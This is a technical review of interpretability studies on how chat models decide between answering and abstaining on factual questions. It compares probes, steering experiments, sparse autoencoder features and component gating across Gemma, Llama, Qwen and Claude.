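Ferrando and colleagues hypothesized that recognition directions "could be used by chat models to induce knowledge refusal", which if anything suggests that some signal has to trigger refusal. They never call abstention the default, although Kazei credits their study with reporting default abstention in Gemma 2, the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues later described in Claude.

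Their results don't establish default abstention either. Adding a strong "unknown" signal makes a model abstain whatever its default, so the near-100% refusal rate doesn't show what the default is. The "known" feature is more relevant, since the Claude account depends on recognition inhibiting abstention. Adding this feature reduced refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and did not reduce them in Llama. Gemma refused often enough for a larger reduction to be possible, because removing the "unknown" direction prevented many refusals.

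That removal is the most informative result because, in the crude model of abstention where an unrecognised entity scores b + u, it sets the unfamiliarity signal u to zero without pushing it negative, leaving only b. A model that abstains by default would still abstain, but Gemma 2 2B mostly stopped, which implies that b was negative for many of the questions it had been refusing.

The default could still be positive, because the altered weights cannot write anything along the "unknown" direction. If the chat format adds a constant push that lies partly along that direction, the push would belong to b, and the operation would have removed some of b together with u. The test is less conclusive for Llama, where removal had a smaller effect. The remaining refusals could come from a positive default or from signals of unfamiliarity in other directions.

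The search could not have found a feature that is active by default, because it selects features by the difference in how often they activate on known and unknown entities. A feature that is active on every chat prompt, like the general chat features in Claude, is active on all the entities in both groups, so its separation score is 1 − 1 = 0. Dictionaries trained on base models may also have no feature for the chat format at all.

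Claude may treat every name as unfamiliar until it recognises the name. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature was inactive on 47% of the new songs, so it does not activate whenever recognition fails. This is some evidence that Gemma does not treat names as unfamiliar by default, at least for titles.

At least 41% of those songs activated neither of the model's two features. These songs are close to the neutral prompts needed to measure b directly, although other features may carry the same signals. The researchers used the songs only to check the features and did not ask the chat model about them.

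The comparison between base and chat models shows that features formed before any assistant training can control refusals afterwards. This suggests, as Ferrando and colleagues argue, that assistant training put an existing mechanism to a new use. Next-token prediction rewards distinguishing entities a model has facts about from those it doesn't, so it is not surprising that Gemma, Llama and Claude have similar recognition signals. But developers train assistants in different ways, so the response a model learns to attach to the signal could differ between models.

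### Recognition without abstention

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve chat models in Polish, using questions about 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented ones. The models came from four families: Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and two families adapted to Polish, Bielik and PLLuM. In every family, a linear probe could distinguish real entities from invented ones before the model began its answer.

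Part of this could come from the form of the names. A classifier that used only the characters in a name ranked a real and an invented entity correctly up to 79% of the time. But on the largest model in each family, the probe did so 86% to 93% of the time, so it was detecting more than the form of the names.

The signal also persisted when the language of the question changed. Brzezinka trained probes on questions in Polish and tested them on the same questions in English, and the reverse, in six Bielik and Gemma 4 models. The probes kept 96–101% of their accuracy (measured by the same ranking test) at separating well-known entities from invented ones. When the test also used entities that the probe had not seen, the Bielik models kept 98–100%, but the two Gemma models kept only 74–93%. The names stayed in Polish throughout, so this is evidence that the signal does not depend much on the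 wording around a name. It does not show whether names in another script would work equally well.

Of the four largest models, only Gemma 4 12B ever abstained, doing so in 246 of 400 answers about invented entities and 533 of 1,200 about real ones. The other three never abstained in 1,600 answers each, even though their activations distinguished invented entities from real ones. Qwen3 14B answered every question and was nearly always wrong. An unfamiliarity signal that a probe can read is therefore not enough to produce abstention. The signal also has to influence the reply, and in these three models that influence is either missing or too weak to cause abstention.

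The connection between entity recognition and refusal is strong in Gemma 4 12B. Brzezinka steered the model at a single layer along the difference between its average activations on well-known and unfamiliar athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up biographies for them instead.

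These pushes were about 39% and 13% of the residual-stream vector's length, far smaller than those in Gemma 2 2B, although they acted at every token position. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal, and at the relevant strengths they reduced the output to gibberish. This rules out a generic effect of steering, but the comparison is a coarse check on whether the direction represents familiarity in particular. The experiment also tested the direction on the same 42 athletes per group used to estimate it.

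The direction runs from unfamiliar to familiar, so a push along it raises the recognition signal k and lowers the unfamiliarity signal u at the same time. The complete loss of refusals is therefore not clear evidence of the inhibition by recognition that was so weak in Gemma 2 2B. A large enough push would make a model answer whatever the value of b.

The variation in refusals across topics is better evidence about the default. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal. The older Gemma 2B also refused almost every question about basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues excluded players from their search for features that predict wrong answers.

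Gemma 2 2B's stock refusal includes the phrase "personal details like birthplaces", and its training may have discouraged answers about private individuals for reasons other than ignorance. If so, b would be higher for people than for cities, and a Gemma model could abstain by default on questions about people but answer by default on questions about cities. The published Claude experiments used only people's names, so the same doubt applies to them.

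### Attribution graphs for open models

The most direct comparison would be to ask an open chat model the same questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan and trace the results. The tools to do this already exist. *CodeCircuit (2026)*, which studied whether attribution graphs can reveal errors in generated code, used the open-source library Circuit-Tracer on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with public transcoders and a single GPU. Each graph could keep up to 8,192 feature nodes.

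*Risk and Refusal* (2026) applied attribution graphs to small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to study replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. No transcoders were available for the Qwen model that wrote the replies, so the researchers traced its replies through a different Qwen model. They say all their graphs are descriptive, showing which concepts recur in a model's responses but not what causes them.

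Neither project concerns abstention for lack of knowledge. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the Claude hallucination experiments, including the interventions, on an open chat model. Experiments on a base model can show how recognition promotes an answer, but they would not be a substitute because a base model has not had the assistant training that would make it apologise to a user.

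Even with a chat model, failing to find Claude's circuit would be hard to interpret. Gemma Scope has no sparse autoencoders trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and dictionaries trained without chat data can miss refusal features, as the Claude study found for safety refusals. A graph built from base-model features could lack a "can't answer" group either because Gemma has no such mechanism or because the dictionary has no feature for it.

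## Probes and steering in Qwen, Gemma and Llama

In a single-author preprint dated November 2026, Kazei claims that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer unless something in the question triggers a refusal. This is the most direct claim that a model has the opposite default to Claude's. Kazei ran the same questions through Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and used probes, steering and a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of the differences between the models. The claim about Qwen is plausible, but the best evidence for it is how rarely Qwen models abstain, and the experiments on the model's internals add less support than they seem to.

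The work is also new and has had little checking. Kazei discloses that Google's Gemini generated the questions and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the analysis code and the first draft of the paper. The code and questions are public.

### Questions that are old but hard

Studies of what a model knows often compare easy questions with questions about events after its training cutoff. In such a set, nearly all the questions the model gets right are old, and nearly all those it gets wrong are recent. A probe that seems to predict correct answers may therefore only be distinguishing old questions from recent ones, which it can do from the year in the text.

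Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, breaks this link by adding obscure questions about older facts. The training data probably contained the answers, but a small model is likely to get them wrong. One question asks which actor from *In the Heat of the Night* won the Best Actor Oscar in 1968. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen confidently named someone else. A probe that detected only dates would not help predict which of these older questions the model gets right.

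The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen answered them with reasoning mode off, then graded its own replies in a separate prompt.

| Type of question | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 | 143 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 | 153 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 | 488 |

Qwen refused none of the older questions, although it got 156 of them wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff.

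Some of these refusals are false claims rather than admissions of ignorance. One stated that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of January 2025. The grading was also inconsistent, since Qwen's similar denial that Ridley Scott had directed a sequel to *Gladiator* was graded "wrong". Gemini, grading the same replies with web search, agreed with Qwen on 87% of them but marked 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers, so perhaps a quarter of the refusals in the table are closer to hallucinations.

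An automated audit of 400 questions about events after the cutoff flagged 22 for a wrong reference answer or a false premise, and another 43 as ambiguous. These problems matter less for studying refusals, because a wrong reference answer can cause a correct reply to be marked wrong but cannot cause an answer to be counted as a refusal.

### What a probe adds to the question text

Kazei trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. To see how much of their success came from the wording of the question, he also trained four classifiers that had no access to the model's activations. One used the words and word pairs in the question. Another used simple features such as its length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalised words. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added whether the question was well-known,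 obscure or post-cutoff. The measure of interest is

margin = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the best text classifier

The table gives the results for distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. The "majority" column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Model | Majority | Best text classifier | Best probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 points |
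| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 points |

In Qwen and Gemma, the activations contain information about the coming refusal that the text classifiers could not extract from the question. Llama's margin is within the variation between test samples, but Llama refused so often that the probe had little room to improve on guessing. When tested on equal numbers of refusals and other replies from two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's probe beat the text classifiers by 18.4 and 25.4 points.

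A small positive margin can arise by chance, because the comparison is between the best of 29 probes (one for each layer's output and one for the input) and the best of only four text classifiers. When Kazei shuffled the labels, the margin averaged 0.6 points and rarely exceeded 1.3. Qwen's margin of 7.4 points is well above that, but it depends on the grading. With Gemini's labels, the probe's lead over the word-based classifier falls from 7.7 points to 3.9.

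Claims about self-knowledge look much weaker when probes are compared with text classifiers. A probe that predicted whether Qwen's answers were correct was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing "incorrect" and 80% for a text classifier that was given the type of question. On the obscure questions alone, the probe scored 2.5 points below the best text classifier.

On other tasks, too, probes may do little better than simpler predictors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would solve logic problems. Its probes ranked a success above a failure 68.3% of the time, compared with 68.1% for a combination of the model's token probabilities and simple facts about the problem, such as its length and the depth of the proof. But *Structured but Silent* (2026), which used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities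 a query calls for, found that they outperformed text-based classifiers when the wording was misleading. On 220 such queries, the probes were right 79% of the time and the three classifiers about 62%.

None of these margins is direct evidence of a model's default. As Kazei points out, the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its activations just before the first word must contain some trace of that decision. In the crude model of abstention, where b is the default, u the signal of unfamiliarity and k the signal of recognition, a successful probe may have found the total score, which exists both in models that abstain by default and in models that answer by default.

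### Steering the first word

To find out what Qwen's refusal direction does, Kazei first compared it with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. The ten closest tokens were all versions of "as", including Chinese equivalents. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe had apparently learned to detect the opening word.

He then added the direction to the residual stream once, after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. He did this for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. Steering strengths are multiples of the typical length of the residual-stream vector, and positive values push towards refusal.

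| Original reply | Result after steering | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens with refusal words | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Full reply is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Full reply is a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Full reply is wrong | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
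| Correct | Full reply is correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |
| Correct | Full reply is wrong | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 33% |

At a steering strength of 0.9, nearly all the replies that had been wrong answers opened with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals. Doubling the strength did not change this. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the unsteered model answered Luis Llosa. The steered model began with "As of 2024" and then named a different wrong director.

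Kazei got a similar result without steering. Making "As" the first word of the reply turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals, and making it "No" turned 27%. With only 30 questions, these rates are indistinguishable from the 30% that steering produced, so steering appears only to select the first word.

Pushing away from refusal had a stronger effect. At −1.2, most refusals turned into false answers, while 93% of the correct answers stayed correct. Preventing refusals did not uncover hidden knowledge. Pushing towards refusal did more harm to correct answers, about a third of which became wrong once the model had opened with refusal words.

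Random directions of the same length did much less at moderate strengths. At −0.3, they left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place. But at −1.2, one of the three random directions turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers, so the results at the largest strengths deserve some caution.

The place where Kazei intervened limits what steering can reveal about the cause of a refusal. After the last layer, the model only rescales the vector and compares it with the fixed vector for each token. With steering, the logit of token v is

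z_v = e_v · [g ⊙ (x + αd)] / rms(x + αd)

Here x is the residual-stream vector, d is the steering direction, α is its strength and e_v is the vector for token v. The rescaling divides the steered vector by its root-mean-square size, rms, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant in g. As α grows, the logits approach those of d alone. Strong enough steering towards "As" must therefore make the model write "As", regardless of how the model chooses its answer without steering.

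Kazei demonstrated this by training a direction solely to raise the probability of refusal openings, using only this final step of the network. At a strength of 0.3, it changed the first token on all 201 held-out wrong answers, while the probe's direction changed it on 35%. These two directions and a third, from a sparse autoencoder, are between 50 and 81 degrees apart, but all three produce the same outcomes when the steering is strong enough.

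In the crude model, a push at this point adds directly to the abstention score and does not change u, k or b. Model A abstains by default and Model B answers by default, but both score −1 on a recognised entity and +2 on an unrecognised one. Adding 2 therefore makes both abstain on the recognised entity, and subtracting 3 makes both answer on the unrecognised one. Kazei acknowledges that the direction shows where the model writes its decision but not how earlier layers reach it. For the same reason, the steering results cannot show which default Qwen has.

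The experiments on the other two models used the same method but were harder to calibrate. In Gemma, Kazei intervened at layer 19, several layers before the last. A push toward refusal about six times the length of the residual-stream vector turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but equally strong pushes in the opposite direction produced garbled text. Pushes at strengths of 0.3 and 0.9 turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions. Pushing Gemma away from refusal at those strengths left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place.

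Llama had given only 12 wrong answers to questions about events after its cutoff, and the strongest steering pushes were about eight times the length of its vector. These pushes increased refusals in both directions, which suggests that their size mattered more than their direction. Without steering, all 12 replies opened like refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not aware of", before offering an answer, so a reply can start towards abstention and still turn out to be a hallucination.

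### The search for a hallucination feature

Kazei next looked for features associated with refusals and with wrong answers. He used Qwen-Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models. The relevant autoencoder has 32,768 features and represents each vector with 50 of them.

One feature on the refusal side, whose direction points towards the token "As", was active on every refusal. Adding it made a refusal opening the most likely continuation on all 30 wrong answers tested. Several others seem to track a cautious or official style. One is active on hedges about the present moment, and another on words like "hereby" and "respectfully".

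The same search found nothing comparable for wrong answers. The feature that best separated them from correct answers was active on words about awards. It appeared on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, and it marks a topic on which Qwen is weak. The next best features included one for the Nobel Prize and one for "In" followed by a date.

Kazei infers that Qwen has a special state for refusing but not for hallucinating. On this view, a hallucination is an ordinary attempt to answer when the model lacks the fact.

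The failure to find a hallucination feature is weak evidence for this, partly because the search covered only one dictionary at one place in the network. That dictionary came from the base model and accounted for only half the variance in the chat model's activations, so it could easily have missed such a feature. *HalluSAE* (2026), which used a dictionary of about 131,000 features, reports individual features that correspond to particular kinds of hallucination, such as confusing one entity with another.

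In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models, but not Qwen, and trained classifiers to detect hallucinations from fewer than 0.1% of each model's neurons. On TriviaQA, the classifiers were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions, so the researchers interpret these neurons as promoting compliance with whatever the user asks.

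Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons again predicted hallucinations, but 19 of the 22 selected in Gemma were highly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so the method could as easily have picked others. Switching off the nine neurons found with TriviaQA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, a change too small to suggest that they act as a switch for hallucination. Gao and colleagues measured activity while the model was writing its answer, whereas Kazei looked before it started writing and found no marker, so the two results are compatible.

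Even an exhaustive search that found a refusal feature and no hallucination feature would not show whether a model refuses by default. If Qwen worked as Lindsey and colleagues believe Claude does, its abstention features would be active when it refused, and recognition would switch them off when it answered, whether the answer was right or wrong. The search would then find a feature that marks refusals but none that distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones, which is what Kazei found.

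Recognition features would distinguish the two accounts better, but Kazei's search was unlikely to find them because it looked after the last layer, at the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found such features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, at the last token of a name.

The refusal-opening feature was also active on 49% of the wrong answers, where its average activity was about a third of its average on refusals. This makes it harder to treat refusal as a separate state. In many of Qwen's hallucinations, some process apparently promoted a refusal opening but was too weak to produce one, which fits two competing pathways at least as well as an answering default with an occasional refusal trigger. The feature may not be specific to refusals, though, since "As of 2024" can also introduce an answer.

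### Whether Qwen answers by default

Qwen refused none of the older questions, but this may not mean that it answers by default, because the obscure questions in ConfabQA often name famous things. The question about Rod Steiger mentions the Academy Awards and a well-known film, and another asks who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974. A model that abstains by default could recognise these names, stop abstaining and then fail to recall the answer. Lindsey and colleagues explain Claude's false citation of a paper by Andrej Karpathy in the same way.

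Questions about things the language model does not recognise are more informative. In the crude model, such a question scores b + u, and u can only push towards abstention. If the language model answers anyway, b + u is at most zero, so b must be too. Behaviour can therefore identify the default of a language model that never abstains on unfamiliar names, but not of one that does.

Qwen models come close to this. Qwen3-1.7B answered about 16% of PopQA questions correctly and refused only 1.7%. It refused 1.2% of TriviaQA questions. It surely knew some of the entities in those questions, but Brzezinka's Polish study, described earlier, included invented ones. Qwen3 14B answered every question about the invented entities, although a probe could distinguish them from real ones. Unless its recognition features are also active on invented names, this model answers by default on those prompts.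 It is reasonable to expect the same of Qwen3-1.7B, though the two models differ in size and the experiments used different languages.

The evidence on what makes Qwen abstain is less clear. Kazei suggests that Qwen abstains when a question shows signs of concerning events after the cutoff. Such signs are not enough by themselves, because Qwen gave wrong answers to 246 of these questions, nearly all of which name a year. Among the post-cutoff questions, the probe still beat the best text classifier by 9.6 points at predicting refusals, so something besides the wording affects the decision. Qwen may also have abstained because the event or film was unfamiliar, and ConfabQA cannot separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from that of a recent date. Most of the post-cutoff questions also came from files written to elicit refusals.

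Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma rather than Qwen, because Llama refused 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. This evidence is only behavioural, and Llama might simply have a more sensitive trigger than Qwen.

A recent date can't be the only trigger for refusal in Llama, because Kazei's totals imply that it also refused about 25 of the 57 pre-cutoff questions that it failed, and it refused 31.5% of TriviaQA questions. Unfamiliarity could be the trigger instead. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the "unknown" direction prevented far more refusals than adding the "known" one, and Ferrando and colleagues report a similar but weaker pattern in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. If anything, this favours a trigger over a default that recognition switches off. There is good evidence that the two families differ in how readily they abstain. They may differ in the sign of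 b, but nobody has shown that for Llama.

### Signals of whether an answer will be correct

The models also differ in how much information their activations contain about whether an answer will be correct. Kazei again compared probes with text classifiers, using samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Margin on PopQA | Margin on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
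| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 points | +9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.8 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 points | +21.3 points |

The Qwen3-4B result controls for model size. Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, but its margin is close to the smaller Qwen model's, so parameter count does not explain Llama's advantage.

Refusals counted as incorrect in this comparison, so Llama's probe might have succeeded mainly by predicting refusals. When Kazei excluded them, margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained, so most of the signal concerns whether an attempted answer is right. Llama's signal also generalises. On question sets it was not trained on, the probe kept 81% of its average advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Qwen's and Gemma's probes did slightly to clearly worse than that baseline.

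A signal like this could be a better basis for abstaining than familiarity with a name, because it would have indicated that a model recognised the researcher but did not know the paper. We don't know whether Llama uses it that way. Kazei steered with the correctness direction only in Qwen, where adding and subtracting it had similar effects and mostly changed the same few borderline answers.

Other work suggests that a model can contain a useful signal that has little effect on its replies. *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a LessWrong post, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its own tendency to abstain. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found signs of unanswerability in models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters that still answered impossible questions about mathematics and code. It attributes these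 failures to poor routing, meaning that the signal does not reach the mechanism for refusing. In the crude model, u would be close to zero even though a probe could detect unfamiliarity. A model with that fault and a negative b would behave much like Qwen, and strengthening the connection between the signal and refusal could make it abstain more often without changing its default.

Kazei attributes Llama's stronger signals to a training stage that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and says the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. This is doubtful for Gemma, because Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage in the Gemma 2 report about training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of any one training stage, because Llama and Qwen differ in pretraining data, architecture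 and post-training.

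## Locating the decision in the components of ten models

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each attention head and MLP layer contributes to a model's choice between answering and abstaining. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral and Phi-4 families. This appears to be the broadest study of the mechanism so far. Probes and steering experiments, by contrast, usually test one direction at a time, and the refusal direction that Kazei steered in Qwen acts only after the last layer.

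They report that components promoting an answer tend to act earlier than those promoting abstention, and that the later components often correct too weakly. This seems to be evidence against abstention by default, but their method for selecting components cannot detect a push that is the same on every prompt, as a default would be.

### The answer-abstain margin in practice

The questions came from three benchmarks, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions:

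- KUQ asks general questions without any context. The unanswerable ones concern things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 provides a passage. The unanswerable questions sound plausible, but the passage does not answer them.
- MuSiQue requires the model to combine facts from several documents. For the unanswerable questions, one of the necessary documents is missing.

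The answer-abstain margin Δ(x) is the logit of the best answering token minus the logit of the best abstaining token. If "Paris" is the best answering token, with a logit of 14.2, and "I" (as in "I don't know") is the best abstaining token, with 12.9, the margin is +1.3 and the model leans towards answering. If "I" had a logit of 15.0, the margin would be −0.8 and the model would lean towards abstaining.

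Nguyen and colleagues count 17 tokens as abstaining, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and every other token as the start of an answer. They built the list from the models' own abstentions on 1,000 separate questions, which helps explain why the sign of the margin so rarely disagreed with the full reply. Most of the mismatches were replies that began as answers and then turned into abstentions. The list may work less well elsewhere. In Kazei's study, Qwen3-1.7B's refusals nearly always began with "As", which is not on the list, so the margin would have counted them as answers.

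On average, the margin was higher for a randomly chosen answerable question than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81.1% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50%. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable ones. Averaging the results for the ten models shows that the balance of errors depends on the benchmark:

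| Benchmark | Answerable, but leans towards abstaining | Unanswerable, but leans towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 24% | 33% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 22% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 42% | 10% |

The models also differed in how often they leaned towards abstaining on answerable questions. Ministral 14B did so on 9% of them and Qwen 3.5 9B on 45%. By contrast, the older and smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost never refused PopQA or TriviaQA questions. Readiness to answer therefore varies within the Qwen family, though the two Qwen models were also tested on different questions.

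### Splitting the margin into contributions

Let r be the final residual-stream vector and c_k the output of component k. If a is the best answering token and i the best abstaining one, the margin is

Δ(x) = (e_a − e_i) · [γ ⊙ r] / rms(r)

where e_a and e_i are the vectors for those tokens, γ holds the learned constants of the final rescaling and rms(r) is the root-mean-square size of r. If we hold rms(r) fixed, each component contributes

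v_k(x) = d(x) · c_k(x), with d(x) = γ ⊙ (e_a − e_i) / rms(r)

One of the KUQ questions asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can. Its margin was +7.94, and Nguyen and colleagues list the 20 largest contributions from the components they selected:

| Source | Contribution |
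|---|---|
| MLP in layer 19 | +8.27 |
| Nine other components that push towards answering | +4.35 |
| Ten components that push towards abstaining | −8.09 |
| Everything else in the network | +3.41 |
| Margin | +7.94 |

Without the layer 19 MLP, and with nothing else changed, the margin would have been −0.33 and the model would have leaned towards abstaining.

KUQ labels this question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, so the reply counts as a failure to abstain. But the reply is fairly sensible, unlike inventing a sport for Michael Batkin, so some of the 27% are probably not hallucinations in the ordinary sense.

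### Sorting the components by gating

A component can contribute a lot to the margin without affecting which questions the model answers. To find the components that affect this choice, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). Nam and colleagues multiplied each attention head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, and trained the gates to improve the model's performance on a task. They called a head "facilitating" if it helped performance, "interfering" if it hurt performance, and "irrelevant" if it made no difference.

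Nguyen and colleagues extended this to MLP layers. Their task is to give answerable questions high margins and unanswerable ones low margins. The training has three phases:

1. Fit the gates to the task alone, to provide a shared starting point.
2. From there, continue training while a constant pressure pushes every gate open.
3. Return to the starting point and train again while a constant pressure pushes every gate closed.

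A component counts as answer-promoting (the paper's term is "commitment-promoting") if its gate stays open in the third phase, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed in the second. A component whose gate follows the pressure in both phases counts as irrelevant.

Gating every component would take a lot of compute, so the researchers first selected 72 to 87 candidates per model whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that were classified the same way in at least eight runs. This repetition is a sensible precaution, because Nam and colleagues found that 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs, but only a small fraction were consistently so.

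The remaining components form the "commit-abstain circuit", which ranges from 16 components (Gemma 12B) to 64 (Phi-4 14B), with a median of 5.2% of all components. Adding up only the circuit's contributions gives a margin with the same sign as the full margin on 88.4% of questions.

The names of the two classes are easy to misread. Let y be 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, and let θ_k be the number that sets the gate through the logistic function σ. With the other gates fixed, the gradient of the task loss L over a batch of B questions is

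∂L/∂θ_k = −(1/B) Σ (2y − 1) v_k(x) σ′(θ_k)

The factor 2y − 1 is +1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the expected gradient is therefore proportional to −diff_k, where

diff_k = (mean v_k on answerable questions) − (mean v_k on unanswerable questions)

Training opens the gate when diff_k is positive and closes it when diff_k is negative. The class depends on where the contribution is larger, and not on whether it pushes towards an answer. Four hypothetical components illustrate this:

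| What the component does | Mean v_k, answerable | Mean v_k, unanswerable | diff_k | Expected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes an answer when it detects the needed information | +3 | 0 | +3 | Answer-promoting |
| Promotes abstention when it detects missing information | 0 | −3 | +3 | Answer-promoting |
| Promotes an answer, especially on unanswerable questions | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
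| Promotes abstention equally on every question | −2 | −2 | 0 | Irrelevant |

Nguyen and colleagues give the third example themselves and explain that the label does not reflect the sign of the contribution. The second example matters more here. By the same rule, a head that promotes abstention exactly when the model should abstain would count as "answer-promoting". The original terms, facilitating and interfering, describe the classes better.

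### Early answers and late corrections

On unanswerable questions, the total contribution to the margin, summed from the first layer onward, rose until about 80% of the way through the network, whether or not the model went on to abstain. If the model abstained, the total then fell sharply. If the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling.

The two classes of component show a similar order, with answer-promoting components tending to come earlier. The first 70% of layers had on average 2.5 answer-promoting components for each abstention-promoting one, while the network as a whole had nearly equal numbers of each. The ratio in these early layers was above 1 in all ten models but above 2 in only four. In Gemma 4B it was 1.2, lower than the model's overall ratio of 1.4 (21 to 15), so that model shows little sign of this order.

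Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models gradually build toward answering and that a late correction often fails to reverse this. This resembles the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that on the Batkin prompt the route to abstention overrode the route to answering.

Late suppression also occurs in tasks unrelated to abstention. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that neurons promoting particular tokens become more common in the second half of the network, but suppressing neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) likewise found the highest density of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model it studied. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the final layer suppresses the predicted answer during factual recall, perhaps to avoid large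 losses from confident mistakes.

This suppression can also make answers worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models counting the characters in a word and found that late layers suppressed a correct count that earlier layers had encoded. A general tendency toward late suppression could explain why the margin eventually falls even when the model answers, but not why the fall begins earlier when the model abstains, so some of the correction is probably specific to abstention.

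The order of the contributions is also weak evidence of when a model makes its decision, because v_k measures only a component's direct effect on the output. If a head in an early layer detected an unfamiliar name and an MLP near the end responded by promoting "I", the decomposition would attribute the whole effect to the MLP.

Steering experiments suggest that earlier layers also influence abstention. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used matched questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They took the difference between Qwen3-4B's average activations on the two kinds of question, across 64 pairs, and used it as a steering direction at each layer in turn. Adding the direction made the model abstain more and subtracting it made the model abstain less, with the effects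 concentrated in the middle layers. Random vectors had no effect. Abstention may therefore be at least partly decided well before the late layers that write it into the output.

### Removing and amplifying the components

Nguyen and colleagues tested what the two classes do by removing each one from the models and counting how often the sign of the margin changed. The percentages are shares of all 1,500 test questions, averaged over the ten models.

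| Class removed | Abstention became an answer | Answer became abstention | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Answer-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

Removing the same number of random components from outside the circuit lowered AUROC by 0.069, so the answer-promoting class matters for distinguishing the two kinds of question.

The expected result in the first row depends on two models. Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped 52.9% of questions towards an answer in Llama 3B and 44.8% in Phi-4 mini. Across the other eight models, it flipped an average of 9.2% towards an answer and 9.5% towards abstention. In most of the models, removing these components did not consistently make the model more likely to answer.

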